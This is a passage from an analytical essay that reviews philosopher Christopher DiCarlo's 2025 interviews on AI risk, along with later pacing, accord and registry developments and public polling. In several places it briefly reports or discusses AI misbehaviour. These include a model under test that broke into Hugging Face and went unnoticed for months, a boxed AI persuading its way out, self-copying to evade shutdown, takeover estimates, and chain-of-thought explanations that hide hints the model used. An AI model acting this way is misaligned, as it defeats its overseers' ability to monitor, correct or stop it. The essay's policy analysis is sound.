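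Pinker was right that a scare could change minds, including some that DiCarlo had thought the race would keep from changing. But waiting for a scare is risky. The message board went unnoticed for months and was discovered only because of the break-in, and a more capable system that was better at hiding might give no warning.

### "None are letting up"

In January 2025, DiCarlo said of the companies that "none are letting up". This was a fair description then, but it is no longer literally true. Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay and that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its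 models to safety-related work.

Pausing pretraining for six weeks is a real commercial sacrifice. In a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei points out that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the pause may give everyone else little extra time. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports an estimate from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, that it would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. The estimate is so small because Anthropic's staff can keep improving their methods with existing models during the pause, and the January run will benefit from what they learn.

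As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop the next, a less conspicuous promise that may matter more. Lifland estimates that keeping this up throughout AI's takeoff would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their figure doesn't independently confirm Lifland's. On these estimates, Amodei's proposals fall well short of the "extra year or two" he had hoped pacing might gain.

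DiCarlo's claim therefore needs a small correction, because one company has slowed down a little, to its own disadvantage. The race has hardly changed, which is roughly what one would expect from his argument, since a company that slows down alone loses part of its lead and can't make the others follow.

### An accord, registries and inspectors

DiCarlo's remedy has three parts. The first is an accord on what developers may and may not do. The second is the registries he regularly calls for. The third is an international body that could inspect developers and punish those who broke the rules. He models it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material into weapons. The third part depends on the first two, because inspectors need rules to enforce and a list of places to visit.

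DiCarlo wanted an enforceable accord, but the one that now exists is weak. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that President Trump called it "morally binding". The companies agreed to four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. However, the accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Enforcement is left to the companies themselves, and no Chinese company signed it.

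*AI Model Registries* (2024), the proposal from Convergence and Gillian Hadfield, is more specific about the second part. Each government would keep a central database of the most advanced models, including commercial and safety information, and developers would have to report a model before releasing it to the public. That deadline leaves a gap, because a company could use a powerful model privately for months to build a still more powerful one without having to register anything. DiCarlo's version would catch this earlier because developers would declare what they are building. Amodei now wants the law to require risk assessments whenever a company begins training a new frontier model or using one internally.

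The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a working registry. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks when a general-purpose model crosses a threshold of computing power, or when the developer knows that it will. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

In the interview DiCarlo praised a similar US measure, President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to tell the government about their largest training runs and share the results of safety tests. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day the episode came out. AGORA, a database of AI policy, now lists the order as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order creating a voluntary review of advanced models before release. PPC Land, a trade news site, calls this "a full circle",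 although Biden's reporting rules were compulsory.

Nobody has built the third part, and the IAEA is a less encouraging model than DiCarlo suggests. Its inspectors can report a country that breaks the rules, but punishment is up to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto it. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006. The US and China, the two countries an AI agency would most need to restrain, both have a veto, so DiCarlo is in effect asking for something stronger than the IAEA.

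Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have worked out what such an agreement might contain. The US and China would lead a coalition that restricted the scale of AI training and banned dangerous research, while letting people keep the safe AI applications they already have. Since the two governments don't trust each other, much of the plan covers verification. Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can count, in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. A researcher's idea for training the same model with a tenth of the chips is much harder to detect. So far the two governments have agreed on much less. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomes a hotline between them for reporting incidents.

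### One set of rules or many

Cotton presented DiCarlo with two opposing views of regulation. Ian Bremmer, a political scientist, wants global standards, while Bruce Schneier, a security expert, expects rules to differ from place to place. DiCarlo's plan is closer to Bremmer's view, but the better approach depends on the harm. A Canadian ban on biased lending software would benefit Canadians even if no other country followed, but a ban on training superintelligence would do little to protect them if another country allowed it. People who worry most about extinction therefore need nearly every country to agree, which is also the hardest thing to achieve.

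One advantage of a patchwork over DiCarlo's plan is that it is hard to destroy all at once. Trump ended Biden's order with a signature, but this did not affect the European Act. California later passed its own law on frontier models, SB 53.

Cotton also asked what AI changes, given that attacking a power grid is already illegal. For many crimes, it doesn't change much. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours. They didn't need AI, and more laws would hardly have stopped them, though better security might have.

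AI makes attacks easier, so one person might do what took a skilled team months to prepare in Ukraine. An AI system could also shut down a grid because that happens to help with some other task, and there may be nobody to convict because nobody intended a crime. The Hugging Face break-in was a mild case of this, since the intruder was a model taking a test. Prosecutors can't deter a model with prison, so the law has to put duties on the developer beforehand, such as testing the model and limiting what it can access.

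DiCarlo's plan covers only part of this. With a registry, officials would know which companies had models that could do such damage. It wouldn't stop someone from using a stolen model or one that anybody can download. Inspectors who punish a company after a blackout, like the police, act too late to prevent it.

### The benefits he names

DiCarlo isn't against AI, and he gave Cotton several examples of how it can help medicine and science. They have held up well, and the best evidence is for mammography. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) describes a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women. Radiologists working with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, without raising more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings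 were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could have been due to chance. The trial hasn't shown that AI-supported screening reduces deaths.

Early detection of pancreatic cancer is promising but less settled. The disease kills most patients because doctors usually find it late. In *Large-scale pancreatic cancer detection via non-contrast CT and deep learning*, Kai Cao and colleagues (2023) tested a program on the scans of 20,530 patients. It found 92.9% of the pancreatic lesions and wrongly flagged only about one in a thousand patients without lesions. It would still be a poor test for everybody, because screening 100,000 American adults would raise about 100 false alarms, while roughly 25 of them develop pancreatic cancer in a year. It makes more sense to run the program on scans patients are already having.

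DiCarlo's scientific example is AlphaFold, which he also uses in his lecture. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind had shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it three months before the episode. Predicting a protein's shape is only the start of developing a drug, which still takes years of laboratory work and trials.

All three examples are narrow AI. AlphaFold will never run a company or resist being turned off. This helps DiCarlo's case more than he seems to notice, because a ban on building AGI would not affect the AI used for mammograms and proteins. The people building general systems say the largest benefits are still to come. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and he mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

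## Radio and podcast interviews for different audiences in 2025

Richie Cotton's listeners work with data, so many of them had probably met arguments about AI before. In the spring of 2025 DiCarlo began to reach people who hadn't gone looking for the subject. On 31 March he appeared on CBS (2025) to explain why AI with no guardrails alarmed him, after President Trump had vowed to remove barriers to American leadership in the field. (CBS is one of the outlets Convergence had listed without details, but this broadcast came too late to be the coverage it claimed from around the end of 2024.)

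He probably reached his largest radio audience through On Point, a national show made in Boston. WBUR says On Point and its other national programme, Here & Now, have a combined weekly audience of 7 million.

### On Point

DiCarlo was the only guest on his first On Point episode, *Ask the ethicist*, which aired on 25 April and ran for nearly 47 minutes. The producers opened their description by asking whether AI would "devastate humanity or uplift it". They introduced him as an author who teaches philosophy at the University of Toronto, but didn't mention Convergence, which was paying to publicise his book. When he returned in October, the show also mentioned his position at Convergence.

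That second episode, WBUR's *What can 'Frankenstein' teach us about AI?* (2025), aired on Halloween and was prompted by Guillermo del Toro's new film. The other guests were a film writer and a political scientist, and DiCarlo spoke only a little over 700 words. The host, Meghna Chakrabarti, first asked him whether AI was a modern Frankenstein's monster. "Perhaps," he said, depending on what we decide in the short time we have. Within a few sentences he moved from five "tech bros" racing to build AGI to a machine that improves itself until we don't know "what it's going to think of us".

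Chakrabarti didn't dispute this, and at one point she was harsher than he was. She played clips of Sam Altman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg promising new science, cures and abundance. She said Robert Oppenheimer had at least seen what his bomb could do, whereas some of today's technology leaders showed only unreflective optimism. When she asked whether that was dangerous, DiCarlo answered, "Oh, extremely." He compared the companies to Thelma and Louise, driving towards the edge of the canyon while the view keeps getting better, and said they see only the benefits.

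The charge of blindness is unfair to several of them. Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis all signed a statement in May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. A moment after making the comparison, DiCarlo described Amodei and his sister Daniela as very concerned, and said Elon Musk had joined a race he thought nobody should be running. Thelma and Louise also know they are driving off a cliff, so the comparison better fits DiCarlo's usual argument that people see the danger and carry on because their rivals will.

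DiCarlo named no benefits of present-day AI on the show, although he had given Cotton several medical examples. Listeners heard about the benefits mainly from men who were selling AI.

DiCarlo also told Chakrabarti that in the 1990s, when he was proposing his inference machine, he drafted "a universal accord for the future of humanity". He had meant to keep the machine boxed, without access to the whole internet. Developers have since connected their chatbots to the web, because customers find them more useful that way. Even strict boxing might fail, because somebody has to read the machine's answers for it to be useful, and a clever enough machine could use those answers to talk someone into letting it out.

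Eileen Hunt, a political scientist at Notre Dame, gave the programme's other view of AI. In her reading of Mary Shelley's novel, the creature turns violent because his maker abandons him. She therefore doesn't see the book as a warning against science, but thinks that if we make thinking machines, we owe them something like a good upbringing. She also discussed the scene where Victor Frankenstein, having half built a companion for the creature, imagines the pair breeding a species that destroys humanity and tears her to pieces in front of the creature. Hunt compared Victor's fear to Nick Bostrom's arguments about superintelligence, and blamed the cruelty of this act for the deaths that follow.

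By DiCarlo's reasoning about small chances of extinction, though, Victor may have been right. His family suffered terribly because of the precaution, but humanity survived. Hunt's alternative also depends on the creature being much like a human child. He wants company and would probably have responded to kindness. Parents can work with instincts children are born with, but nobody knows whether an AI would have similar ones.

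In a recorded comment, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson warned of a "Turing trap", in which researchers build imitations of people when they could build tools that help people do new things. He said imitations concentrate wealth and weaken workers. DiCarlo responded by discussing job losses and a universal basic income, but did not address Brynjolfsson's suggestion that we could choose to build different machines. That suggestion would have helped his argument, because the medical programs he praises are tools of this kind.

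With about a minute left, Chakrabarti asked whether cherishing people more might lead to better regulation. DiCarlo agreed, but said that the race could become a "Manhattan trap" in which nobody wins. The phrase is the title of a paper by Corin Katzke, who worked at Convergence, and Gideon Futerman. They argue that the usual reason for racing, the decisive military advantage that superintelligence would give one country, undermines itself because it also gives a rival a strong reason to attack before the machine is finished.

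DiCarlo's last point was that unplugging the machine wouldn't work, because it would already have found another source of energy. This is one of his less convincing arguments. A data centre that uses as much power as a town can't switch to another supply without anyone noticing. A machine that had copied itself onto other people's computers would be much harder to turn off. According to Bernstein, DiCarlo did mention systems running many copies of themselves in his Santa Barbara lecture. It's a pity he didn't make that point to this larger audience.

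### More dangerous than nuclear weapons

In his notes to Keen On America, Andrew Keen reports DiCarlo's view that AI is potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, because it could manipulate and control whole systems and could destroy humanity without human intervention. Keen calls him a "self-styled" ethicist, though DiCarlo has a doctorate in the subject. He also calls Convergence an AI consultancy, but it is a non-profit.

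The point about human intervention is the best part of the argument. A nuclear weapon does nothing until people decide to use it, and those people can refuse. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly decided that it was a false alarm. Deterrence also works only because leaders don't want to die. An AI pursuing its own goal might not depend on anyone who could refuse, and might have nothing to fear from retaliation.

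Other differences between AI and bombs also support DiCarlo's case. Engineers design a warhead and know what it will do. Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), an interview with Nate Soares, discusses the idea that developers grow AI systems more than they craft them, so the systems may acquire drives that nobody chose. Someone who steals a model, unlike someone who steals a bomb, can also run as many copies as he can afford computers for.

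However, about 12,000 nuclear warheads already exist, while superintelligence doesn't yet. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a full nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine. DiCarlo's 5% chance of extinction implies 400 million expected deaths. Nuclear war would match that if its chance over the same period were 8%, and nobody can say with confidence that it is lower. Which risk ranks higher therefore depends on two guessed probabilities. AI ranks clearly higher only if one also counts the people who would never be born after an extinction, since some people would probably survive even a very large nuclear war.

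DiCarlo sometimes claims instead that controlling AI is more important than preventing nuclear war. A Publishers Weekly reviewer called this hyperbole when it appeared in his book. But it is easier to defend than the claim about danger, because a smaller risk can deserve more new effort if far fewer people are working on it.

The comparison with nuclear weapons helps DiCarlo's case least on control. An essay from the think tank CIRSD points out that private companies do most AI research, whereas governments built the bombs and could bargain over them. The same essay says a complete freeze on AI has about as much chance as the Baruch Plan had. That was the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control, and the Soviet Union rejected it and tested a bomb three years later. The IAEA, DiCarlo's model, was founded in 1957, when three countries already had nuclear weapons.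 He wants an agency in place before anyone has dangerous AI, but nobody managed this with nuclear weapons, since even the Baruch Plan came a year after the United States had used them.

Some experts now take AI acting without people more seriously than Keen's tone suggests. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) reports that Christiano, who leads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, sees a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, unless development slows. He also thinks people might have very little chance of controlling a system even if it had trained entirely inside a data centre. This is one person's estimate, and Jerry Kaplan says such fears are mistaken in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026). But Christiano has run alignment research at OpenAI, so it's harder to call him self-styled.

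### Business listeners, improvisers and engineers

Mitch Joel, whose podcast is for people in business and marketing, published timed chapters for his hour-long interview with DiCarlo. The table groups the chapters by title, so it shows only roughly how much time they spent on each topic.

| Subject of chapter | Time (minutes:seconds) |
|---|---|
| Ethics, regulation and international cooperation | 16:15 |
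| The race, misuse, misalignment and techno-selection | 11:31 |
| Hopes and dangers together | 10:29 |
| What the public can do | 2:55 |
| Medicine | 2:49 |
| Whether AI is a bubble | 2:27 |
| Introduction, systems, the pioneers' motives and the book | 12:29 |

The interview spends about four times as long on danger as on medicine, the only benefit with its own chapter, and longer still on rules. This mix is calmer than On Point's. The chapter on the bubble is the most distinctive, and a natural topic for investors and marketers. A crash in AI shares would probably delay DiCarlo's dates by reducing funding for chips and staff. But it wouldn't show that he was wrong about the technology, just as the dot-com crash of 2000 didn't show that the internet was a fad.

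In *Christopher DiCarlo: The Ethics of AI* (2025), a podcast episode from the Chicago comedy theatre The Second City, DiCarlo discusses cooperation, a subject familiar to improvisers. He calls AI a prisoner's dilemma, in which everybody does better if all cooperate but one defector could ruin it for the rest. Even if 20 developers each had a 95% chance of keeping an agreement, independently of one another, the chance that all of them kept it would be only 36%.

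DiCarlo's remedy is that we "grow up super-fast" and realise that we need to cooperate. This wouldn't help in a true prisoner's dilemma, like that of the two racing companies. It could work if defectors knew they would die along with everyone else, because then nobody would want to defect. In that case, his work of spreading the warning would be worth even more than he claims.

Adario Strange asked on the MARS Magazine Podcast which companies were closest to AGI. In Santa Barbara that autumn, DiCarlo answered that Altman was closest, that Zuckerberg was trying to hire people away from successful projects, and that America was thought to be ahead of China.

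The Good Question Podcast and the Finding Genius Podcast, which probably carry the same recording, both advertise three technical subjects: the "relation of systems", information theory and "chain of thought". In chain of thought, a language model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. DiCarlo lists this as a benefit in his lecture because a medical AI can explain how it reached a diagnosis. But the explanation may be incomplete. When researchers at Anthropic added hints to test questions in 2025, their model Claude 3.7 Sonnet often used the hints but mentioned them only about a quarter of the time.

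Jim Euchner interviewed DiCarlo for a journal read by managers of industrial research. In *The Race and the Perils of Superintelligence*, Euchner and DiCarlo (2025) again discuss private companies and weak oversight, but they ask more of their readers, urging them to build critical thinking and moral reasoning into the development of AI. Readers can act on this advice at work right away, but it is vaguer than what DiCarlo asks of governments, and an engineer who took it seriously would still need to know when to refuse a task.

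### What he asks the public to do

DiCarlo describes a route to AI governance that involves more steps when he addresses the general public. He told The Second City's listeners that his job is to inform the public so that they can inform politicians and vote for the governance they want. In Santa Barbara, he also suggested that people try several chatbots themselves, which is sensible because it's hard to judge a technology without using it. The October On Point episode ended before he could recommend any action to listeners.

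The best evidence that talking to politicians can work is an episode DiCarlo mentioned in Santa Barbara, though the account is slightly garbled. According to Bernstein, he said that even Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican member of Congress, wanted to keep AI regulation in Trump's "Big Beautiful Bill". The bill actually contained a clause to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Greene voted for the bill, then said that she hadn't known about the clause and opposed it. After state officials of both parties and campaigners protested, the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the clause. Defeating a bad clause is easier than creating a new international agency, but American voters and legislators did make a difference within weeks.

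### Are people hearing this for the first time?

DiCarlo says most people are only now learning of the danger and that his lecture audiences are amazed and angry. He told The Second City's listeners that people most often ask him "Why are we just finding out about this now?" and why the government isn't doing more.

Polls make this hard to believe of the public as a whole. In April 2023, almost two years before his book came out, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI might end the human race, and 46% were at least somewhat concerned. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 American adults in June 2025. About 95% had heard at least a little about AI, and half were more concerned than excited about its growing use, while 10% were more excited than concerned. That autumn, the Future of Life Institute polled 2,000 American adults and found that 64% wanted no superhuman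 AI until it was proven safe, or none at all. The institute campaigns for restrictions, so its wording may be slanted, but its result is consistent with the other polls.

Even so, DiCarlo could be partly right. A pollster who asks about human extinction introduces the idea, and someone who answers "somewhat concerned" may never have thought about it before. Pew's respondents may have been worrying about jobs or faked videos. Many of them had surely never heard of recursive self-improvement, and an hour on that subject could well shock them.

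By the second half of 2025, warnings about AI risk were widely available. In July, Ethan Mollick, who teaches management at the Wharton School, complained on On Point itself that public conversation dwelt too much on potential catastrophes and too little on making AI work for people, as WBUR's *Are we thinking about AI the wrong way?* (2025) records. In September, a book with a much starker message than DiCarlo's was a New York Times bestseller, and its co-author discussed it in Bateman and Soares (2025), *Will AI Kill Us All?* 1A, the public-radio programme that produced *The peril and opportunity of artificial superintelligence*, has since broadcast on the subject twice.

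People who attend a lecture on AI and the future of humanity are unusual, and a speaker is likely to remember the angriest of them. Bernstein, who wrote up the Santa Barbara lecture, had spent time in MIT's AI laboratories since his teens and had already listened to a long interview with Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky. He recorded questions about careers, data centres, wealth and whether a superintelligence would cooperate, but neither of DiCarlo's two most common questions. He may not have written down every question.

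The fear is much older than DiCarlo's audiences. Hunt told Chakrabarti that newspapers of the late 1820s and 1830s were already comparing Charles Babbage's calculating machines to Frankenstein's creature. But the public didn't treat AI as urgent in 2025. Americans told pollsters that AI worried them, but very few named it when asked for the country's most important problem, and politicians pay more attention to the second answer. When people ask DiCarlo why the government isn't doing more, he says that the public doesn't know, but this lack of urgency is probably a better explanation.
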